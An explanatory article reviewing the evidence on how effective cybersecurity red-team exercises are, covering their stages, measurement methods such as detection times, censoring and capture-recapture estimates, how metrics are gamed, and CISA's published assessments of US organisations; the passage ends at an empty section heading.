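# How effective are red-team exercises in cybersecurity? The evidence on their outcomes

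## What a red-team exercise is and what it is meant to achieve

A red-team exercise is an attack that an organisation commissions on itself. Security professionals, called the red team, act as a real intruder would and pursue a goal that would harm the organisation if a criminal or foreign spy achieved it, such as controlling a payment system or copying customer records. The organisation's own defenders, called the blue team, usually don't know that an exercise is under way. This secrecy lets one exercise test whether the defences keep an intruder out, whether anyone notices one who gets in, and how staff respond. Under the definition in the glossary entry *red team exercise* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the attempt must reflect real-world conditions and target the organisation's "missions or business processes", not just one machine or program.

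### One exercise from start to finish

Two documents together show most of the stages of a red-team exercise. The *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) is the European Central Bank's guide to testing banks and other financial firms. The other document describes an actual exercise in 2023, when the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect US federal networks, spent about eight months testing a large, unnamed civilian federal organisation.

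Before the exercise, the organisation and the red team agree on what the red team may attack, by what means and for how long, and on who is responsible for the damage if a system goes down. Mani (2022), in *Strengthening Cybersecurity With Red Team Engagements*, calls these terms the rules of engagement and says both parties should sign them before testing begins. The ECB requires contracts to rule out blackmail, threats, bribes to employees and the deliberate interruption of critical services. This caution is reasonable, since the tests run on live systems and could crash them. For each system in scope, the organisation also sets at least one "flag", a concrete objective for the red team to reach. Under the ECB's scheme, a hired intelligence firm first works out which real attackers would target the particular bank and how. An exercise of this kind, run on live systems under a regulator's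 supervision, is called a threat-led penetration test, a slightly misleading name because it is a full red-team exercise.

A few insiders have to know about the exercise. These trusted agents (the ECB calls them the "control team") keep it safe and secret, and can halt it at any moment. The ECB wants some of them at the top of the chain through which staff report security incidents, so that they hear when the blue team raises an alarm and can step in before somebody calls the police.

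The red team then does reconnaissance, collecting what an outsider can learn about the organisation's people and internet-facing systems. In the 2023 case, CISA's team found a web server that lacked a security update, and the names and job titles of employees who dealt with the public. It first got in through the server and through a deceptive email that one of those employees opened. The team promptly told the trusted agents about the server, but the organisation took more than two weeks to install the update. In the meantime, somebody published a ready-made attack for the flaw, and an unknown third party exploited it.

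Sometimes the red team can't get in, or the defenders throw it out. Stopping there would leave systems deeper in the network untested, so the trusted agents may give the red team access and let the attack continue. An exercise, or a phase of one, that starts with access granted this way is called an assumed breach. eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* describes a case that CISA made public in August 2026. The defenders isolated all three machines that the red team had first compromised, each within 20 minutes. After the restart under assumed breach, the team still found routes to privileged systems through badly configured accounts and cloud services. Without the restart, the exercise would have shown only the defenders' quick response.

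A red team's first foothold is usually an ordinary employee's computer, and the team has to gain privileges, meaning the rights of an administrator, before it can move to the systems that matter. At the federal organisation, the team did this using a file of passwords that a former employee had left on an open shared drive. Two of the accounts in the file had passwords more than eight years old. The team then achieved domain compromise, which is control of the central system that manages an organisation's accounts and computers, and moved from the victim's network into those of partner organisations.

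Time to detect is the interval from the attacker's first action to the defenders' recognition of it. In this case the defenders never recognised the attack, and after five months CISA's red team informed the security operations centre (SOC), the staff who watch an organisation's systems for attacks and respond to alerts. Parts of the organisation had already seen signs of the attack. Security software had quarantined several of the red team's tools, including the one in the original email, but staff did not always read its alerts as part of their daily routine. System administrators had spent weeks looking into odd network behaviour without the SOC knowing.

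Once the exercise is disclosed to the defenders, known as the blue team, the red team works with them. Under the ECB's timetable, the red team delivers its report within four weeks of the end of the attack, and by the tenth week the blue team has written down what it saw at each step. The two teams then review the attack together. CISA's team spent three months on this stage, with weekly discussions, and withheld the specific traces of its attack so that the defenders would have to develop their own ways of detecting it.

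The tested organisation then fixes the weaknesses that the exercise found. The ECB asks for a plan that states each weakness's root cause, its remedy, the date for fixing it and who is responsible. The federal organisation removed more than 30 per cent of its service accounts (accounts used by programs rather than people), changed most of the passwords on the rest, and rebuilt whole groups of servers from scratch.

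The last step should be a retest, which repeats the earlier attack to check that the weakness is gone, but it is easy to leave out. Under the ECB's scheme, the attestation that closes a test confirms that the test followed the rules. The authority issues it after approving the repair plan, which may be long before anyone makes the repairs.

### What other tests would and would not reveal

Organisations buy several other services that sound similar to red-team exercises. An invented haulage company, Harrow Freight, has four problems it does not know about. Its booking website lets one customer read another's invoices. A file of administrator passwords sits on a shared drive. Security alerts after six in the evening go to a mailbox that nobody opens until morning. Only the finance director may order a shutdown of the dispatch system, and she has no deputy when she is on holiday.

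A penetration test searches a defined system for exploitable weaknesses, usually with the defenders' knowledge. If Harrow orders one for the booking website, the testers will very likely find the invoice flaw and several others like it, but they will not find the password file, which lies outside the system they were hired to examine. The ECB likewise says that penetration tests at real firms give detailed and useful results, often on one system in isolation, but leave out the full course of an attack on a whole organisation.

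With a bug bounty, Harrow would pay any outsider who reports a flaw. Many people with different habits might examine the website over several years, which is more scrutiny than any two-week test can give. But they would not have permission to explore inside the company, so the bounty would leave the other three problems in place. Companies also need to clean up after such schemes. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes a red team that, after its deceptive emails failed, got in through a remote-control script left over from the target's vulnerability-reporting programme.

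In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through an imaginary attack without anyone carrying one out. When Harrow's managers do this, somebody asks who can shut down dispatch while the finance director is away. Nobody mentions the mailbox that receives the alerts, because they all believe someone reads it.

In a purple-team exercise, attackers and defenders work openly together and repeat attacks to improve detection. Harrow's defenders would learn which techniques set off no alert, and could write a detection rule the same afternoon. They would probably also miss the unread mailbox, because everybody is at their desk and watching on the day of the session.

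The red team would have a good chance of finding the password file, and it would find the mailbox by working at night and meeting no resistance. If the blue team did notice the attack, the exercise might also reveal the missing deputy. The invoice flaw could easily go undetected, because a red team needs only one way in and, once it has that, has little reason to go back and list the others. Harrow would get a convincing account of one route through the company. A manager who wants an inventory of weaknesses would need a different service.

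### Tiger teams and the "penetrate and patch" objection

Both the practice and the main argument against relying on it are older than the internet. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted one computer in the Pentagon to serve users with different security clearances. One candidate was Honeywell's Multics, probably the most secure operating system on the market. Two Air Force officers, Karger and Schell, attacked it and reported in *Multics Security Evaluation* (1974) that they had found serious holes in the hardware, the software and the procedures around them. They also planted a hidden entrance, or "trap door", in the copy of Multics that the developers worked on, and then confirmed that Honeywell had shipped the trap door to the Pentagon. It remained there until about a year after the report appeared, although the report had hinted at it.

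Karger and Schell wrote that a "tiger team", as such a group of expert attackers was called, "can only show the existence of vulnerabilities but cannot prove their non-existence". They also did not believe that patches would cure systems whose designers had never made security a basic requirement. They thought such systems needed rebuilding around a core small enough to be proved correct. This is the objection to "penetrate and patch", the practice of repeatedly finding holes and fixing them. An organisation that does this has fewer known holes but still does not know how many are left.

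In *Thirty Years Later* (2002), Karger and Schell still argued that when a team finds nothing, the only conclusion is that this team found nothing. Testers cannot trigger a trap door that opens to a secret key if they lack the key. Karger and Schell also recalled a Honeywell press release announcing that the Air Force had found some problems, that all of them were fixed, and that the Air Force now "certified" Multics. The announcement was false, but a finished round of testing invites the same inference.

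The objection is logically unanswerable and applies to every exercise in this field, but it is weaker as a reason not to test. Karger was working for an ethical-hacking group at IBM by 2002, and both men accepted that penetration testing finds some kinds of weakness that people can then repair. In *A Penetration Analysis of the Michigan Terminal System*, Hebbard, Fishman and colleagues defended the method as a cost-effective tool until better designs arrived, and stressed how much the attackers learned from the work. The Multics attack also led to security improvements. Honeywell had at first turned down an Air Force proposal to make them because it considered Multics secure enough already, but the attack supplied evidence that it wasn't.

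Persuasion was also the main achievement of the best-known early military exercise, Eligible Receiver, in June 1997. Martelle (2018) reconstructs the exercise from declassified papers in *Eligible Receiver 97*. A red team from the National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence service, played North Korean, Iranian and Cuban forces. Using off-the-shelf equipment and tools publicly available online, it got far enough into Defense Department networks to seriously degrade military command and control. One of its leaders later said that the defenders were "on the run" by the third day and that his team had used about 30 per cent of its capabilities. That is the attackers' own account, and much of the record is still secret. The consequences are easier to check. In December 1998 the department set up its first joint command for defending computer networks, a forerunner of today's US Cyber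 Command.

### Five meanings of "effective"

Eligible Receiver changed an institution, but that doesn't tell us whether it made American networks harder to break into. People arguing about red-teaming often treat these as the same thing. "Effective" can mean any of five things, each of which needs its own evidence: the exercise finds weaknesses, the organisation then fixes them, the defenders get better at their job, the result gives a true picture of the organisation's security, or real attacks do less damage afterwards.

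The easiest claim to support is that exercises find weaknesses, because a single report is enough. CISA's account of the 2023 attack, for example, lists sixteen findings. But finding out how many weaknesses a team missed requires several teams to attack the same target independently.

The red team has little control over whether the weaknesses it reports are fixed. The usual measure of repairs is the remediation rate, the share of reported weaknesses that the organisation has fixed, ideally with a retest to confirm each fix. The evidence has to come from people who check months or years later, and an organisation's own claim that it has fixed a weakness is less reliable.

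Testing whether defenders have learned from an exercise means comparing their performance before and after it, preferably on attacks they have not met. CISA reports measurable improvements in response times during its three months of joint work with defenders, though the agency was assessing its own exercise. Through practice, the same defenders had become good at spotting their organisation's internal red team, which favoured particular techniques. When CISA arrived and used different ones, it evaded nearly all their detection.

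It is harder to claim that an exercise gives a true picture of security, because the results can mislead in either direction. Real attackers may prepare for months and ignore the law, while the red team has a contract and a deadline, so a failed attack may make the defences look stronger than they are. Giving the team access and inside information can make them look weaker. The ECB says that its tests do not end in a "pass or fail" and describes them as snapshots. Testing the accuracy of the picture would mean checking whether another team would get similar results, or whether the results predict anything about later incidents.

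Red-team exercises are ultimately meant to reduce losses from real attacks, but an exercise's own results cannot demonstrate that it does so. That would require comparing organisations that run exercises with similar ones that do not. Similar organisations are hard to find, because a company that pays for a red team probably also has more money, more security staff and more to steal than one that doesn't.

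## How the results of an exercise are measured

The simplest result of an exercise is whether the red team reached its goal. *How can CISOs make sense of Cyber Red Team results?*, a guide for heads of security from the training company MCSI, recommends summarising an exercise as yes-or-no answers on whether the team met each agreed goal. Any board can understand such answers, but they leave out how hard the attack was. A red team that copies a company's customer records from an ordinary clerk's account has exposed a worse problem than one that first spent three weeks taking over the whole network, but both count as a yes. MCSI therefore also asks what privileges the team needed, how many machines it had to take over, and whether it still reached the goal after the defenders noticed it. The result also depends on who sets the goal, since an organisation can pick one it knows is well defended.

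Some red teams score how difficult their attacks were. Adobe's *A smarter way to measure red team impact*, which the software company updated in February 2026, describes a scale that rates each stage of an attack from 1 to 5. The rating depends on the kind of flaw the team exploited, the sophistication of its tools, the skill involved and the time it took. Getting in with a simple, publicly available attack may score 1, while using a complex "zero-day", an attack on a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, may score 5. If last year's team got in at level 1 and this year's needed level 4, the defences have probably improved, even though both teams got in. But a team that already had a zero-day may never have checked for an easier way in, so its high score would reflect its choice of attack. The scores in Adobe's published example are made up, so outsiders can't judge how well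 the scale works in practice.

Counting findings is probably the weakest of the common measures, although it seems precise. AppSec Labs' *What 890 security engagements actually find* reports 6,643 findings from one testing firm's work between October 2021 and August 2026, most of it penetration testing. Each engagement produced between 0 and 73 findings, with a median of 5, and 234 engagements produced none. A client with no findings may have a secure product, or the product may have been small and the test short. Testers also decide what counts as one finding, so twelve servers with the same old password can appear in a report as one weakness or as twelve.

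Grading the findings by severity helps only a little, because red teams often get through by combining minor weaknesses. A tester who found Harrow's unread mailbox in isolation might well grade it "low", even though it is the reason nobody would stop an attack at night. Adobe rejects counts of both bugs and operations as measures, because neither shows whether the defenders are getting better at stopping attackers.

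### Detection, containment and eviction

Calculating what share of the attacker's actions the defenders detected requires a list of actions they should have noticed. CISA's exercises provide one. In a three-month assessment described by CISA (2023), the red team first tried to stay hidden and then, in a second phase, tried to provoke a response. Most of the actions meant to provoke a response got none, according to Industrial Cyber's *CISA red team shares key findings to improve network monitoring and hardening*.

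The list is useful to the people who write detection rules because each missed action points to a particular gap. The percentage is less useful, because defenders who notice nine noisy scans of the network but miss the theft of the password database have detected 90 per cent of the actions. "Detected" is also ambiguous, since it can mean that a system recorded the action, that software raised an alert, or that a person did something about it. In CISA's 2023 exercise, security software reacted to the red team's tools, but nobody recognised the attack.

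Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that the only measure worth reporting for a security operations centre (SOC) is whether it detects and responds to attacks in time (Infosecurity Magazine, *No Metrics Are Better Than Bad Metrics in the SOC, Says NCSC*). He recommends red-team and purple-team exercises because real attacks should rarely get inside a well-defended organisation, which leaves too few cases to measure. Help Net Security's *The metrics killing your SOC, and what to use instead* quotes him as saying that the purple team is often better value, because it can use the time not spent hiding to try more routes.

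Another advantage of exercises over real incidents is that the red team knows when it got in. Investigators of a real intrusion have to work this out from logs, which may no longer exist. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), which draws on the security firm's investigations during 2025, describes intrusions using one stealthy program that lasted 393 days on average. Organisations typically keep logs for only 90 days. The median "dwell time" in all Mandiant's cases, from break-in to discovery, was 14 days. For espionage and for North Koreans who had got themselves hired as IT workers, it was 122 days. The true median for all intrusions is almost certainly longer, because victims don't call in investigators for intrusions they haven't noticed. Dwell time is also a poor measure of the defenders' skill, because in 14 per cent of Mandiant's cases the victim learned of the intrusion from the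 attackers, as happens in extortion.

Adobe's red team measures three intervals:

- Time to detection starts with an action that should set off an alert, and ends when the alert reaches the people who respond to incidents.
- Time to containment starts with the alert, and ends when the defenders have blocked the channel through which the attacker sends commands.
- Time to eviction ends when the defenders have removed every foothold, including the spares that an attacker leaves in case they find the first one. In a real intrusion they can never be sure that they have reached this point, but in an exercise the red team has a list.

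The choice of starting point can greatly change the result. Suppose that a red team enters Harrow's network on the morning of 1 March and installs a hidden way back in. It does nothing conspicuous until seven in the evening on 15 March, when it runs a program that sets off an alert within a minute. Somebody opens the mailbox at eight the next morning, and the defenders remove the last foothold on 18 March. By Adobe's definition, the time to detection is 13 hours. Measured from the attacker's first action, it is 15 days. A software vendor that measured from the start of the program to its product's alert would report one minute. Adobe's account gives two starting points for the time to eviction, the initial alert and the installation of the first foothold, which here produce 3 days and 17 days. Two organisations' times are comparable only if both measured between the same events.

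### Exercises that end undetected

The average time to detection can be misleading because some exercises end before anyone notices them. Suppose an organisation runs three exercises. The defenders detect one after 2 days and another after 10, but never detect the third, which ends after 90 days. The average for the detected exercises is 6 days, which makes the defenders look better than they were because it leaves out their worst performance. If they had also missed the attack they detected after 10 days, the average would have fallen to 2 days even though they had performed worse.

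The undetected exercise still provides information, because its detection time must be more than 90 days. Statisticians call such an observation censored. Censored observations are common in medicine, where some patients are still alive when a study ends. The median can still be calculated here, because the missing time is the longest of the three whatever its exact value, so the middle one is 10 days. If the defenders miss more than half of the exercises, the median is also unknown and can only be reported as "more than 90 days".

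Miyagawa and Ebihara studied the same problem in programs that watch a stream of data and should raise an alarm when it changes. In *Accurate Evaluation of Quickest Changepoint Detectors via Non-parametric Survival Analysis* (2026), they proved that leaving out the cases a program missed makes its average delay look too short. They correct this with the Kaplan–Meier estimator, the standard tool for survival times in medicine. For red-team exercises, the estimated chance of staying undetected beyond time t is the product of (1 − d/n) over all detection times up to t, where n is the number of exercises still running undetected just before each detection time and d is the number detected at that time.

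In the example, the chance of staying undetected falls to 2/3 on day 2, when the defenders detect one of the three exercises. On day 10 they detect one of the remaining two, so the chance falls to 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, where it stays. The area under this curve is the average time undetected within the first 90 days: 2 × 1 + 8 × 2/3 + 80 × 1/3 = 34 days. Entering 90 for the missing value and taking a simple average gives the same answer. The method is more useful when exercises differ in length. If a fourth exercise ended undetected after only 5 days, it would count as running on day 2 but not on day 10, and the chance of staying undetected beyond day 10 would be 3/4 × 1/2, or 37.5 per cent.

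The calculation assumes that when an exercise stops is unrelated to how close the defenders were to detecting it. This is often untrue of red-team exercises. A team that meets weak defences may reach its goals and stop within a week, when those defenders might have taken months to notice it. The estimate would then be too favourable to the defenders. Three exercises are also too few for a reliable estimate, whatever the formula. The results themselves are most informative: two of the three exercises were detected, after 2 and 10 days, and one went undetected for 90 days.

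Repair times have the same problem. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (2026), which examines how long vulnerabilities remain in the core of the Linux operating system, treats those still open at the end of the study as censored, meaning that their full lifetimes are unknown. Organisations are often less careful with open findings. If a company fixes six of ten findings after an average of 20 days and the other four are still open a year later, an "average time to fix" of 20 days describes only the six.

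The remediation rate, 60 per cent in this case, does reflect the unfinished work. Its main defect is that a new password counts as much as a rebuilt network, so an organisation that wants a high rate will do the easy repairs first. Even a retest shows only that one attack has stopped working. If Harrow's defenders have only set their software to detect the red team's program, they will pass the retest, but a slightly altered program will still get through.

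### What a failed attack proves

Suppose instead that all n of the red team's attempts fail. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance p of success, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5 per cent, because any higher success rate would make n failures even less likely. Solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n for large n.

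Doctors know this shortcut as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* credits it to the statistician Hanley, who published it in 1983, and urges surgeons to remember it before they conclude that a technique is safe because no patient has yet been harmed. After 30 failed attacks, the success rate could still be as high as about 10 per cent. After one failed attack, it could be as high as 95 per cent (using the full formula, since 3/n would give 300 per cent). An exercise in which the red team fails to reach its goal counts as one failed attack, so it is very little evidence that the next attacker will fail too.

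This doesn't mean a manager should assume the next attack has a 95 per cent chance of success. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that cautious upper bounds can backfire when used in later calculations. They prefer to combine the result with existing knowledge, and write that it is "better to be candid than conservative". Suppose a manager's knowledge of similar organisations is worth ten earlier exercises, with the attackers succeeding in eight. Adding the new failure gives an estimated success rate of eight in eleven, or 73 per cent. This estimate depends heavily on the manager's starting assumption, but other people can see that assumption and argue with it.

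According to O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, the rule of three also requires independent events with a constant probability. Attacks on one organisation meet neither condition. Thirty deceptive emails that meet the same filter are closer to one attempt than to thirty. If an employee reports the first email, the defenders may block the rest. The same team brings the same habits to every attempt, but it learns from its failures, so the thirtieth attempt may be more likely to succeed than the first. In the extreme case, where the first failure guarantees all the others, 30 failures provide no more evidence than one, and the bound goes back to 95 per cent. The number of attempts alone doesn't show where the bound lies between 10 and 95 per cent.

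Even a valid bound covers only attacks like the ones the team tried. If a team sends thirty emails and all of them fail, the result is not evidence about whether an attacker could get in with a stolen laptop. When a medical study reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the search was, and how many patients the study followed and for how long. The same questions apply to a red team that reports no way in.

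### Estimating the weaknesses that nobody found

A team can't prove that no further holes exist, as Karger and Schell objected, but two teams together can support an estimate of how many remain. In *The Undiscovered*, Geer (2015) proposed using capture-recapture, a method from wildlife biology. Biologists catch some frogs in a pond, mark them, release them, and later check how many of a new catch are marked. The security version needs two teams that test the same target independently.

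Suppose one team finds 20 weaknesses and the other finds 15, with 6 in common. The second team has found 6 of the first team's 20, or 30 per cent. If it is equally good at finding all the other weaknesses, its 15 findings are 30 per cent of the total, so the total is 20 × 15 / 6 = 50. Together the teams have found 20 + 15 − 6 = 29 different weaknesses, which leaves 21 that neither found. For small samples, Geer recommends a corrected formula, (20 + 1)(15 + 1)/(6 + 1) − 1, which gives a total of 47 and leaves 18 unfound.

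The result is very sensitive to the overlap. With 4 weaknesses in common the simple formula gives 75, and with 8 it gives about 38. Whoever counts the overlap therefore has to decide carefully whether two differently worded reports describe the same weakness. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes a similar problem in ecology, when errors in genetic samples make one animal look like two. The "ghost" animals never turn up again, so the population estimate comes out too high.

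Shared methods cause the opposite error, an estimate that is too low, which is probably more serious in security. Suppose a network has 100 weaknesses, and the usual tools and training can reveal only 40 of them. Each team independently finds 20 of the 40, and about 10 of these are found by both. The estimate is then 20 × 20 / 10 = 40, which leaves out the 60 difficult weaknesses. Together the teams have found 30 weaknesses, which appears to be three-quarters of the total but is less than a third. The estimate is also too low, though by less, whenever some weaknesses are easier to find than others, because both teams tend to find the easy ones and so overlap more than they would by chance. For a similar reason, Microsoft's *Estimating Hidden Bug Count* restricts the method to known kinds of bug, since nobody could count a kind that nobody had yet thought of.

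A test on documents with known defects supports the worry. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) used data from software professionals at NASA who had searched written specifications for defects. The researchers tried several versions of the method on every possible combination of inspectors and compared each estimate with the true number of defects. The median estimates were consistently too low. No version was accurate enough to use with fewer than four inspectors, and the best one for three had a median error of more than 27 per cent. With four or five inspectors, versions that allowed for some defects being harder to find than others had median errors of between 5 and 16 per cent.

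Geer suggested starting with "three or more independent penetration tests against the same target", and on this evidence three would be too few. The exact threshold may not carry over from specifications to computer networks, but few organisations will pay for four red teams anyway. A bad estimate may also be hard to recognise. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, applied capture-recapture to incomplete computer logs for which the true total was known. When the simulated losses fell 20 per cent more heavily on actions that one of the logs could not record, the method's 95 per cent intervals contained the true total only 19 per cent of the time. The intervals were barely wider than before, so a user would have had no warning that the estimate was unreliable.

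An AI model's search of the Firefox web browser provides evidence that security testers share blind spots. Experts had examined Firefox for decades before Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 spent two weeks searching it in early 2026, according to Aggarwal and Singh's *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery*. The model filed 112 reports, and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, confirmed 22 as security vulnerabilities, 14 of them of high severity. Any estimate based on the overlap between earlier human searchers' findings would probably have missed many of these. Aggarwal and Singh also conclude that software vulnerabilities were "always dense", meaning too numerous to deal with one at a time, but the Firefox figures don't establish that. Their estimate of 8,000 vulnerabilities in a typical target comes from invented inputs, and both work for HackerOne, which sells vulnerability testing.

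Instead of estimating the total number of weaknesses, one can estimate how likely somebody is to run into one that nobody has found. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026) does this for ordinary software bugs by dividing the number of bugs seen exactly once by the total number of encounters with bugs. If users have run into bugs 200 times, and 10 bugs appeared only once, at most about 5 per cent of further encounters should involve an unknown bug. In simulations, the average estimate was never below the true figure. But the bound can't be relied on for attackers, because they deliberately look where others haven't, whereas users meet bugs by accident.

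### From a finding to a prevented loss

How much one repair improves security depends on how many weaknesses remain. Geer discusses the security writer Bruce Schneier's question of whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense. Removing one vulnerability is a real improvement if a system has six, but makes no detectable difference if it has six thousand.

Reporting a weakness, even an important one, does not help an organisation unless it then fixes the weakness. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a red team has a 50 per cent chance of finding a given weakness, the organisation has a 40 per cent chance of fixing it once found, and there is a 30 per cent chance that an attacker would otherwise have used it. Of 100 such weaknesses, the team would find 50 and the organisation would fix 20, and 6 of those repairs would close a route that an attacker would have taken. Finding all 100 weaknesses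 would raise that number from 6 to 12, and so would fixing 80 per cent of the original 50 findings instead of 40 per cent.

Each percentage must apply to the weaknesses that remain after the previous step, and these are not a random selection. Attackers and red teams may favour the same easy routes, which would make the 30 per cent too low. If the organisation fixes only what is cheap to fix, the figure may be too high.

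The 6 per cent is also not the share of attacks that the exercise prevents, because an attacker who finds one route closed may take another. Rescorla (2004), in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?*, cites an argument by Anderson that a large number of hard-to-find flaws favours the attacker, who needs only one of them, while the defender has to find them all. But the chain also leaves out everything that an exercise does besides fixing its findings. If Harrow arranges for somebody to read the alerts at night, it may catch an intruder who used a weakness that no red team reported. This is a good reason to measure detection as well as repairs.

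### How measures degrade

All of these measures become less reliable once people's reputations or pay depend on them. Chismon complains that SOC managers count the tickets analysts process, or the time they take to close one, which rewards analysts for dismissing alerts as false alarms without investigating. Counting detection rules encourages analysts to write a lot of bad ones. Rapid7's *2022 planning metrics that matter and curtailing the cobra effect* (2022) describes a real case in which a team of analysts had to approve every new detection rule but had an incentive to deal with alerts quickly. Without needing to be dishonest, they accepted rules whose alerts they could easily dismiss and rejected rules whose alerts took longer to investigate, even when those rules caught more real attacks.

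People who look for flaws respond to targets too. Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, once required reviewers of software designs to find between a minimum and a maximum number of faults per page, according to Geer. Briand and colleagues warn that under such limits inspectors may find just enough faults to pass, whatever the quality of the document. A red team whose fee or reputation depends on the number of findings can raise that number by splitting one weakness into several.

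Chismon's preferred measure, time to detect, is better but can still mislead. Miyagawa and Ebihara note that a detector which reacts faster usually raises more false alarms. Defenders can therefore shorten their detection time by treating everything as an attack, but this eventually leaves them too busy to deal with a real one. Reports of detection time should therefore include the number of false alarms. Defenders can also shorten the time by learning the habits of a familiar red team, as those at the federal organisation had done.

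Managers have the most room to influence the result, because they choose the scope, length and goals of the exercise. MCSI says that in its experience organisations need three to five exercises before they see significant gains, so a head of security should expect several years of bad reports. One whose job depends on the next report has an incentive to order an easier test. Chismon says a SOC manager may use ticket counts to run the team but should not report them outside it. Red-team results can't be kept within the team in the same way, because boards and regulators want to see them, so readers also need to know who set the terms of the test.

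## CISA's published assessments of US organisations, 2022 to 2026

Four advisories that CISA published between February 2023 and August 2026 describe its red-team exercises against five unnamed US organisations. CISA ran the attacks and wrote the accounts, most of them with the organisations it attacked. The accounts cover what both the red team and the defenders did, so readers can often see why an attack worked and what would have stopped it.

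### Two organisations attacked at once

Advisory AA26-237A, "A Tale of Two SOCs", which CISA released on 25 August 2026, is the closest of the four to an experiment. CISA's red team attacked a government body and a water utility at the same time, using similar methods.

At the government body, the red team found a web application with default passwords on several built-in accounts, according to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026). This let the team send phishing emails from an internal address and gain control of four workstations. It then exploited two insecure settings, one that let any user add a computer account to the network and another that let an ordinary user obtain a digital certificate, which serves as proof of identity, in anyone's name, including an administrator's. With administrator rights, the team reached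 three sensitive business systems using passwords stored in plain text and Amazon cloud access keys that never expired.

The red team also read the security staff's email to check whether they had noticed anything. Paganini (2026), in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*, adds that the team recorded keystrokes and took screenshots on the SOC's workstations for the same purpose. The staff noticed nothing until CISA told them about the attack.

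At the water utility, three employees clicked on a link in a deceptive email. Each time, the security software raised a medium-severity alert and the SOC isolated the workstation, the first after about 10 minutes, the second after 2 and the third after 20. Staff wiped and reinstalled the machines before returning them. The red team tried another approach with the trusted agents' help, and the defenders stopped that too (Starks, 2026, *Water sector passes, government sector fails attempts to spot and halt simulated*). The exercise switched to assumed breach only after that. The trusted agents ran the red team's program on a computer with no special privileges, which gave the team roughly the access it would have had if nobody had caught it.

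The utility did much worse from this point on. The red team found a readable password on a server that distributes software to the organisation's computers. The password belonged to a service account with rights over the domain controller, the machine that holds everyone's login details. The team then requested a copy of the controller's password data, as another domain controller legitimately would. The copy included the secret key that the network uses to issue login "tickets", and anyone with that key can forge a ticket for any user.

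The team then moved into the utility's cloud accounts. A disabled account there still owned an application with permission to read and send every employee's email. The red team re-enabled the account, added a new secret to the application, and could then open any mailbox from the public internet. The defenders noticed a hacking tool and an unusual volume of requests, but only after the team had gained access.

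The defenders did better at the edge of the industrial network, which runs the physical equipment. The red team reached a gateway computer between the office and industrial networks, but its program couldn't connect back to the team because the gateway had no outbound internet access. The SOC then isolated the gateway. The team did not enter the industrial systems.

### Why "did the attackers win?" gives the wrong answer

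The two organisations did equally badly when judged by the red team's goals. They differed only in how their defenders responded and where the red team gained access.

| | Government body | Water utility |
|---|---|---|
| Domain compromise | Yes | Yes |
| Sensitive business systems reached | Yes | Yes |
| Cloud accounts reached | Yes | Yes |
| Workstations lost to deceptive emails | 4 | 3 |
| Time until defenders isolated them | Never | 10, 2 and 20 minutes |
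| Source of the access that led to domain compromise | The red team's own attack | The utility's trusted agents |

The last row matters most. Expert Insights' *CISA Red Team Reached Two Cloud Tenants Despite Very Different SOC Maturity* (2026) notes that the domain compromise at the utility came from access that its own staff had restored. A board that saw only the first three rows might conclude that its spending on the SOC was wasted, or even decide not to restart the exercise next time, since the restart turned its defenders' success into a total defeat.

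A fairer report would give the utility two results. The red team could not keep a foothold without help, which reflects well on the people who watch the workstations. Once it had a foothold, it took over the network, which exposed weaknesses in passwords and permissions.

Reporting only the good news would also be misleading, because a real attacker can send more emails next month. If the utility's SOC catches 90 per cent of such attempts, and each attempt is independent, the chance that it catches all of the next ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. An attacker who gets past it will find any readable passwords the utility has not yet removed.

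Isolating a workstation may not end an intrusion either. Logging in to a cloud service gives the user a "token", a temporary pass that saves retyping the password, and a thief can use a stolen token from another machine. Neither organisation had a mature procedure for cancelling stolen tokens, so an intruder could have kept access to the cloud after losing access to the workstation.

### CISA's explanation of the difference

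CISA attributes the difference mainly to people and procedures. The government body's security software raised low- and medium-severity alerts in response to the red team. The utility's SOC acted on medium-severity alerts within minutes, so the government body's software was probably good enough to give its defenders a chance to respond.

The first problem was that normal business at the government body set off thousands of false alarms, many rated more severe than the alerts that the red team caused. Suppose, for illustration, that analysts can investigate 60 alerts a day and always start with the most severe. If normal business causes 50 high-severity false alarms a day, they have time for ten alerts of lower severity. If it causes 70, they never reach the lower-severity alerts, and the backlog grows every day. Removing 20 false alarms a day would then do more good than buying another detection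 product.

CISA therefore recommends learning what normal activity looks like and filtering it out. This risks hiding skilled intruders, who try to look normal. In the 2023 exercise against a federal agency, CISA's red team put its programs on workstations where employees browsed the web, so that its traffic would resemble theirs. A careless filter would have removed the red team's traffic too.

The second problem was organisational. The government body had several SOCs, which used different security products and couldn't see one another's alerts. Its analysts had no written procedure for escalating suspicions and little authority to act on them. Staff examined one real alert, from a server that manages the organisation's computers, but marked it as a false positive because they couldn't work out who owned the server or what it did.

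This episode is better evidence than the comparison between the two organisations, because the attack produced an alert, somebody looked at it, and CISA could identify why the investigation stopped. The red team was reading the SOC's email at the time, so CISA didn't have to rely on the staff's later memories. Confusion over ownership almost certainly caused this miss. It is much less certain that a clear list of owners would have protected the government body, since its staff ignored other alerts for other reasons.

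### What two volunteers cannot establish

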